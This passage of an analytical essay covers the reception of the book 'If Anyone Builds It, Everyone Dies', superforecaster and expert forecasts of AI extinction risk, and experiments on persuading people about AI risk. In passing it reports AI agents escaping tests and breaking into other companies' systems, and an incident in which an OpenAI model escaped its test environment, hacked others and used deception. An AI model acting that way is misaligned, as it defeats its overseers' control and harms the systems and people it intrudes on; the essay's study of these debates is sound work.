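The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and made best-of-the-year lists at Audible and The New Yorker, according to a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025). By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, and more translations were forthcoming, including German and Mandarin.

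The ranking doesn't show how many buyers were new to the subject. A committed following can lift a book in its first week, and advance orders help it onto bestseller lists. Aaronson relayed the authors' request for advance orders in a blog post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People with little else in common praised the book, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Aaronson, who had once doubted that the singularity was near, also urged people to read it. He wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as the authors, and that the least he could do was update his views. He seems to have changed his mind mainly because AI had advanced faster than he expected.

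### What the critics said

Stephen Marche's review in The New York Times was the most hostile. According to the book's Wikipedia article, he compared it to a Scientology manual and to being stuck in a room with students on their first mushroom trip. He also complained that the book never defines superintelligence, but the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that it does so on page 4. Alexander called the review "remarkably bad".

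Other critics asked for evidence. In the magazine Reason, Neil Chilson wrote that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but that he found a "daisy chain" of thought experiments instead (*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, 2026). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) considered the book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom and made a similar complaint. They run a start-up that aims to automate human work, so they have a stake in the answer, as MIRI does. Kraus thought the thesis might be true but was unproven.

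In the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) found the book clear and thought people had a duty to read it, but he objected to its use of history. The book lists dangers that people wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl, but gives less space to predictions of disaster that failed, such as Malthus's warnings about overpopulation or the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

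The complaint about history is one that Yudkowsky taught his readers to make, in his essay on filtered evidence.

The failed prediction is weak evidence about whether the book's argument is sound. Shariatmadari added that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". But the prediction does matter to readers who can't judge the argument themselves and have to decide how far to trust the person making it, and much of the audience for a popular book is in that position.

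Yudkowsky expected to put some people off. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that at some point someone "just has to say what's actually happening". On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* responds to the suggestion of campaigning on milder problems. It argues that solutions to those problems would do nothing about superintelligence, and that conversations with people in Washington had often gone well. Neither answer addresses the complaint about evidence.

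### Sympathetic readers who were not convinced

Some of the most detailed doubts came from people who already worried about AI. Alexander recommended the book but was much less certain of its main claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI almost full time, changed the book's title in *Book Review* to say that everyone *probably* dies.

Collier didn't think a book deserved support just because it drew attention to the danger. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, she wrote that details matter because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and laws. She granted that the book was easier to read than the authors' earlier work but found it less coherent. She also accused them of failing to update their beliefs, a fault Yudkowsky had warned his readers about for years.

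Her objection about policy matters because a reader can accept most of the book's argument and still reject its demands. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has a strong reason to want inspections, safety tests and slower progress. But bombing another country's data centre could start a war, so it is much harder to justify at 10% than at 99%.

Readers with less background reached mixed conclusions too. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who had not thought much about AI risk before, and whom the book left more worried but not wholly convinced. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* came from a reader who had wanted one simple, clear argument and mostly got it. The blogger cipher had many complaints after 49 pages but had changed their mind by the end of the book.

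Williams had a free copy of the book but left it unread because of the title. He picked it up only after people he respected kept recommending it, and he lost patience when the argument moved from a machine nobody understands to a machine that wants the whole Earth for itself. He also thought that using talk of annihilation as an "intellectual trump card" makes a difficult political conversation harder. The title drew attention to the book, but it must also have put off other readers who never wrote a review.

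These few people cared enough to write about the book, and most already knew the blogs where specialists discuss AI. Their accounts show that someone can follow the argument without studying the Sequences first, but not how often it persuades readers.

### The authors' review of the first year

Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written with Duncan Sabien, who had also written CFAR's handbook. The three thought a great deal had changed. AI agents had begun to automate software tasks that take people hours. Anthropic had built a model with, in their view, the hacking ability of a nation state, and over the summer AI agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems. The three also recalled that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, had held up the book in Congress that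 January.

Sherman recommended the book at a hearing and said the title told it all. This is the book's clearest traceable political effect, but it is a small one, because Sherman was already worried and had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007.

A much bigger change in Congress came in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees backed him up. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) contrasted the sudden increase in proposals with years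 of limited action.

Ted Lieu was promoting a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligence. But one senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

By November, Oz Amram, who runs a website that grades politicians' statements on AI, had counted 42 senators and 120 House members who took catastrophic risk seriously. The count is rough because an AI model did the first round of grading, on a scale Amram devised, and he then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House (Amram, 2026, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*).

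### What the book caused

Solender traced the alarm in Congress to Coxon's warning and didn't mention the book. The timing supports him, because if the book had been the main cause, members should have started calling for action in the autumn of 2025, but the rush came almost a year later, within days of Coxon's post. The book may still have helped by making the idea familiar to lawmakers before the insiders spoke. No one has measured that, and MIRI admitted in its 2024 strategy that it found the effects of its publicity hard to measure.

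MIRI's older work may have mattered more. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic employees who publicly supported Coxon, had been a researcher at MIRI. Lawmakers paid attention because the warning came from people who build AI, and some of those people had come to the subject through the small community around MIRI.

Other people were also trying to influence the same politicians. Max Tegmark told Fox that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, linked this to a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference where both Sanders and Bannon appeared.

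The book's main demand, a treaty, has made less progress than AI legislation in general. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, lists half a dozen AI bills in Congress and considers only the Sanders–Casar ban much more ambitious than the rest. MIRI's treaty is one of several stricter drafts that campaigners are debating among themselves.

In Canada, a campaigner for the advocacy group ControlAI began meeting members of parliament in July 2025, two months before the book came out. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports personally briefing more than 135 of them by late November 2026, each for at least half an hour. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement on AI.

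## Whether careful reasoners worry more about AI

Yudkowsky's plan rested on the claim that people dismiss AI risk because they reason badly. If he was right, people who already reason unusually well should worry more than most once they hear the argument.

Superforecasters are a good group for testing whether careful reasoners worry more about AI, because they have a public record of accurate forecasts. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The rest did very well on a public forecasting website. Their accuracy on world politics held up over several years, so it probably wasn't luck.

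### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers.

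The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so it used **reciprocal scoring** for questions that ran past 2030. Each participant gave an estimate and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

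| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030, so part of the disagreement is about when AI might become dangerous.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

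The superforecasters were still concerned about AI. They thought it about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. They put nuclear war ahead only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything.

Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat". He normally allows himself to disagree with experts if they have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but he couldn't use either excuse here. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

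He also suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the argument. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, had complained that the tournament spread its discussions over 59 questions, and said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning. If either was right, the tournament measured what people think after a rushed and patchy discussion.

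### Eight weeks on one question

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped find the concerned group.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Each participant had regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

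| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics.

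Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the institute asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, their lists were much the same. One concerned participant summarised the sceptics' view as "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many separate things would have to go wrong. For the concerned side, the same person offered "non-extinction looks conjunctive", because many things would have to go right. Both sides knew that long chains of conditions are improbable. They disagreed about which outcome needed the long chain, and they couldn't learn that from a lesson on probability.

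The participants also looked for cruxes, in this case questions with answers due by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, he said, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%.

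In summer 2026, AI agents broke into computers. That is closer to surviving on those computers and resisting shutdown than anything people had seen in 2023, but it is still a long way from it.

### Whether staying put is a sign of bias

It is tempting to conclude that at least one group was being stubborn, but a good reasoner can expect to change very little. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% has a probability *q* of learning something that raises the estimate to 1% or more. Then

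$$q \times 1\% \le 0.1\%, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 10\%$$

A consistent sceptic must therefore think it at least 90% likely that they will stay below 1%.

Although the arithmetic gives people good reason not to expect their forecasts to move, it doesn't excuse them for ignoring each other, since the considered opinion of an able opponent is itself evidence. Karger and colleagues thought the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions that wouldn't be resolved soon enough to embarrass them. In support of this, they noted that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. McCluskey's experience suggests how such an overestimate can arise.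 He had spent so much time on Less Wrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who considered recent AI progress hype.

However, the two groups in the follow-up agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

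Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened when a cleverer species arrived, which for large mammals on most continents was extinction. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. I don't think either starting point is a mistake in reasoning, because each is a true generalisation about the past and the dispute is over which one applies to AI.

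The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and it required the sceptics to have given less than 1% in the tournament. A superforecaster who had been persuaded during the tournament would not have qualified as a sceptic. So the study is good evidence about why the two camps differ, but not about how many careful people end up in each.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

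The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI achieved. By the summer of 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
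| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Everyone was too slow, and the superforecasters were slower. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, against 2030 for the experts.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were again further off. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample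 of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

The same data come closest to showing whether careful reasoners worry more about AI. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters were about as worried as less accurate ones.

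By another measure, careful reasoners appear to worry less about AI. The fifth of participants who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, at 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But that top fifth included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who talk to each other a lot, so it may mainly reflect how well they know each other.

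### What superforecasters expected in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

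So superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. Over nine months, their rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 also rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. That was about twice as far as the experts' rating moved. The forecasts may still be too cautious. Asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave median answers of about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

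Although the superforecasters expected more powerful AI, nearly 70% of them predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The survey did not cover extinction, and someone can expect AI to be good overall while thinking it has a 1% chance of killing everybody.

A survey after the 2022 tournament allows a rough guess at how expecting AGI sooner should change the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk. When told to assume AGI by 2070, they raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. In 2026 the experts' answers implied roughly a 60% chance of AGI by about 2070 (80% × 75%), and the superforecasters' answers were similar. Multiplying that 60% by the 1% chance of extinction gives 0.6 percentage points, which alone would be nearly three times their old estimate. It would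 still be far below the concerned group's 20%, so the speed of progress can't account for most of the gap.

### Scores on reasoning tests

A more direct approach would be to give people a test of reasoning, explain AI risk to them and see whether the high scorers worry more. There seems to be no good study of this kind.

The study closest to this question is *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which is about how critically people think when they use AI tools. Its participants took a four-question test of **cognitive reflection**, the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. A typical question on such tests asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Participants also rated statements such as "I fear artificial intelligence". A general fear of AI could be about jobs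 or privacy, so even a strong link between the two scores would be little evidence about whether careful reasoners worry more about extinction.

Worry about extinction is hard to measure. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. This is a framing error, one of the errors CFAR had tested its participants for. An employee of the institute expected superforecasters and experts to be less affected, but the tournament had not tested that.

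### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that specialists are a self-selected group. The people who go to work on AI risk are those who find the argument convincing, so a poll of specialists partly measures who chose the field. If so, the experts should have social ties to the movement, and experts on other disasters should also be unusually worried about their own subjects. About 42% of the tournament's experts had indeed been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The nuclear experts also put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure and nearly the same ratio as for AI. Half the experts dropped out, against a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the keenest.

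Selection explains how worried people ended up in one place, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. Some of them presumably joined because the argument is good. The superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on questions about the next year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right.

That suggests another explanation, that superforecasters may lean too heavily on past rates when something new appears. If so, we would expect them to underestimate AI progress, do better where old trends continued, and revise upwards as AI improved, and they did all three. This would be a fault in reasoning, but hardly the one the early lessons were meant to correct. Yudkowsky's mammogram problem teaches people to take into account how rare a disease is. A reader who learned it well might consider how rarely new technologies have come close to ending the world,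 and worry less about AI.

Underestimating how quickly AI will improve also only partly explains the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk, because what AI will do is a separate question. Their estimate stayed at around 1% even when they assumed AGI would come.

Finally, the evidence may have left room for reasonable people to disagree. If so, the groups should agree where there are good records and disagree where there are none, and Alexander noticed that pattern in the tournament. The experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies, but disagreed about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. This explanation also fits the lack of a link between how accurate people were and how much they worried. I think it explains more of the gap than the other two, though it is also the hardest to prove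 wrong, since people who were just defending their side would disagree most on the same questions.

The institute could help tell these explanations apart a little by asking the superforecasters from 2022 about extinction again. It went back to a few of them in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and they mostly kept their old answers. But that was before AI won gold at the Olympiad.

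## Why the arguments often failed to persuade, and experiments on what does

The forecasters who disagreed about AI risk had spent weeks on each other's arguments, but most people encounter the arguments for only a few minutes, in a headline, a video or a conversation. For years, most people who heard the warning this way did nothing about it. Some people attribute this to the length of the argument or the way human minds work, and others to the people making the argument.

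### Too many unfamiliar ideas

Yudkowsky attributed the failure to inferential distance. If he was right, even AI researchers should struggle with the argument when its steps are new to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on.

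The experts who knew less about such ideas also tended to worry less. Of the experts who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample had learned the vocabulary for their job. Of the experts, 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, so many of them accepted the idea without knowing the term for it.

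Field also gave each expert one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Russell, the programmer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading should fail to persuade people if inferential distance is the problem, but also if the argument is weak.

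### The resemblance to science fiction

People who hear that a machine might wipe out humanity have probably already seen it happen in a film. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories had polarised opinion and distracted people from what AI could actually do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that films help audiences picture a machine out of control but also make it look like a problem for superheroes.

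Films may do less harm than this suggests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers the research firm's July and August focus groups, which tested how conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI. The second round's script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, then described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but found the danger more plausible than the first round's participants had.

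Engagious credits the real incident, which most participants had not heard of and which horrified many of them. That is plausible, but the firm had also changed other parts of the script and doesn't say how many people took part, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

### Death, doubling and daily life

Trippenbach and colleagues mostly blame three features of human psychology. They admit they inferred these from research on other subjects and had no experiments on AI.

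According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues think a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then trigger this defence. But frightening messages about AI usually raise concern when researchers test them. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, by a campaigner who canvassed for politicians friendly to AI safety, also reports that voters became much more willing to discuss extinction within about six months. Fear of death doesn't fade that fast, so if the campaigner is right, something else had made voters reluctant.

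People might also start avoiding the subject later, after it has frightened them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a June 2026 poll in which 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it among their top two issues. That result would fit avoidance, but it would also fit voters having more pressing worries.

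**Underestimating exponential growth.** Suppose the longest task an AI can finish would take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it is

$$1 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ hours}$$

That is about half a working year. Someone who expects the AI to gain one hour every six months would predict 11 hours. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to guess much too low, even when they are educated and know about the bias.

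This probably doesn't explain much of the resistance. In 2018 the American public expected machines to outdo people at most work far sooner than AI researchers did. People can also understand doubling and still doubt that it will continue. One of Field's experts complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

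**The arguments had no link to the listener's own life.** People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. But people who remember a danger don't necessarily act on it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters about climate change that an AI had written as if from the future. The letters increased the parents' emotional engagement, but the researchers found clear limits to how much such personal messages could increase engagement with climate action.

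Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case for their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war although no viewer had lived through one. They answer that people knew about Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a good answer, but it suggests that people need to know a danger has already happened to somebody, not necessarily to them. The Engagious result also suggests this, since hardly anyone in those focus groups can have been affected by what happened at Hugging Face.

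### Distrust of the people giving the warning

In its first round, Engagious argued that people should worry about AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The argument is awkward because a chief executive who calls his own product dangerously powerful may be admitting a real danger or promoting the product.

The outlet may matter as well as the speaker. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, gave 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI, with 50 people per item. The share who moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction was 52% for The Economist and about 30% for two Fox News items. More than 80% of the relevant participants trusted The Economist to some degree, compared with roughly 58% for Fox.

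With only 50 people in a group, a result near 50% could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, and the items differed in much more than their publisher. Of the two that TIME published, Yudkowsky's article raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item, and the other raised it by about 4. Trust in TIME can't explain that difference, and Yudkowsky's authorship evidently did not put these readers off.

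The community around Yudkowsky has since had much worse publicity, though some of its problems began earlier. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major funder of effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Women in the San Francisco Bay Area described a culture of sexual misconduct among some people in that movement. Ellen Huet wrote in Bloomberg Businessweek in 2023 that the rationalist movement "valorizes extremes", which could give cover to "destructive or despicable behavior". In The New Yorker, Gideon Lewis-Kraus criticised rationalists for giving a home to some egregious ideas, such as scientific racism.

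In 2025 the Zizians, a splinter group of the Bay Area rationalists that heavily emphasized veganism and anarchism, became widely known for their suspected involvement in four murders. That year The New York Times quoted Greg Epstein, a scholar of religion, as saying that the much larger rationalist community would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult.

Anna Salamon of CFAR compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. The group had turned against the main rationalist organisations, accusing them of discriminating against transgender people and of using donations to pay off someone who alleged sexual misconduct. Rationalists argue that it is better to refute offensive ideas openly than to give them the appeal of forbidden knowledge.

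The break with the Zizians is a fair defence against blame for the killings. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that believing their small community must save the world puts people under great strain, which has contributed to mental health crises among several rationalists.

None of this affects whether the argument about AI is sound, but it gives people who can't judge the argument a reason to ignore it. According to *Big bang, low bar*, even before the murders became news, a Washington Post article described the risk as coming from "the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Nobody seems to have measured how many people the scandals put off. The damage was probably greatest among journalists, academics and officials, who are more likely than the general public to look up who is behind a warning.

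### Asking the same people twice

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Observatory's first and larger test in December 2022. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that 500 American and Dutch adults estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

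One of the most effective items was a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings. A reader of the summary watched it and found that it was mostly an interview with James Barrat, author of *Our Final Invention*, who was apparently very good on camera.

The test had no control group of people who saw something unrelated in between. With one, the effect of the news items would be

$$\text{effect} = (20.3 - 13.5) - \text{change in the control group}$$

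Estimates can rise for reasons other than the argument. Participants may think harder about the question the second time, or guess what the researchers hope for, which is easy to do just after watching a video about AI killing everyone. If a control group's estimate had risen by 3 points, the news items would account for only 3.8 points of the increase.

For her other measure, Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction, and found that 40% did. But she grouped those who ranked it lower with those whose ranking hadn't changed. If an article had no effect, but a fifth of people happened to rank AI higher and a fifth lower, she would still have concluded that it raised awareness in 20% of them.

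Participants answered the second time right after reading or watching. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If that holds here, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to 3.4 points, even before allowing for the missing control group.

Georgiadis recruited her participants through Prolific, a website that many of these researchers use to find survey participants. Another reader of the summary, Peter Wildeford, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A control group would show whether an article changed the minds of Prolific users, but conservatives or people who never fill in surveys might still react differently.

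Some tests are weaker still. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 100 people read a short text about AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that it had made them more concerned. He hadn't asked how concerned they were beforehand, and 20 of the readers were his friends and family.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society, but the results on the specialists' main point, that humans might lose control of AI, were inconclusive. The researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to interpret. Such articles can apparently make people feel worse about AI in general without convincing them that humans might lose control of it.

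In the same study, most of the 815 participants read ordinary explanations of AI instead. Half of these readers saw text that used human terms, such as how a model "thinks", and the rest saw text that didn't. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

### Fear, hope and remedies that might work

In an experiment, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read none of them.

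The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low fell by two thirds. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people dismiss any mention of extinction. But readers also found the frightening version less credible, which reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People supported regulation more when they thought it would work. Fear mattered more for support for a six-month pause in AI development, which the frightening article increased most. Readers who felt strong fear or hope were more likely to say they would read more about AI or talk to others about it.

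Random assignment makes the comparison between the articles fair, but it shows less about why they worked. Johanna did not randomly assign who felt afraid or who found regulation believable, and some people might have thought regulation more likely to work because they already favoured it. She also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have affected the results. She herself urged caution because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

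If her result on workable remedies holds up, it is a problem for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's warning is as frightening as possible, and several reviewers liked its practical suggestions least.

### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of that book was a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on March 11, 2026, to about 180 people. He summarised the case for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, raising objections Kestin had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

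The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and a move from one range to the next was enough to produce that rise. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
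|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers shifted their views most, which one would expect if the argument is good and was new to them, but also if they had not yet heard the best replies. The experts shifted the other way, but "20%" of them is two people.

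The audience was far from typical, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, they already put the risk at ten times the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The results also leave out about half of those present, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their study is reasonable evidence that an hour of discussion can shift the views of interested newcomers for at least that evening.

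### Starting with jobs and children

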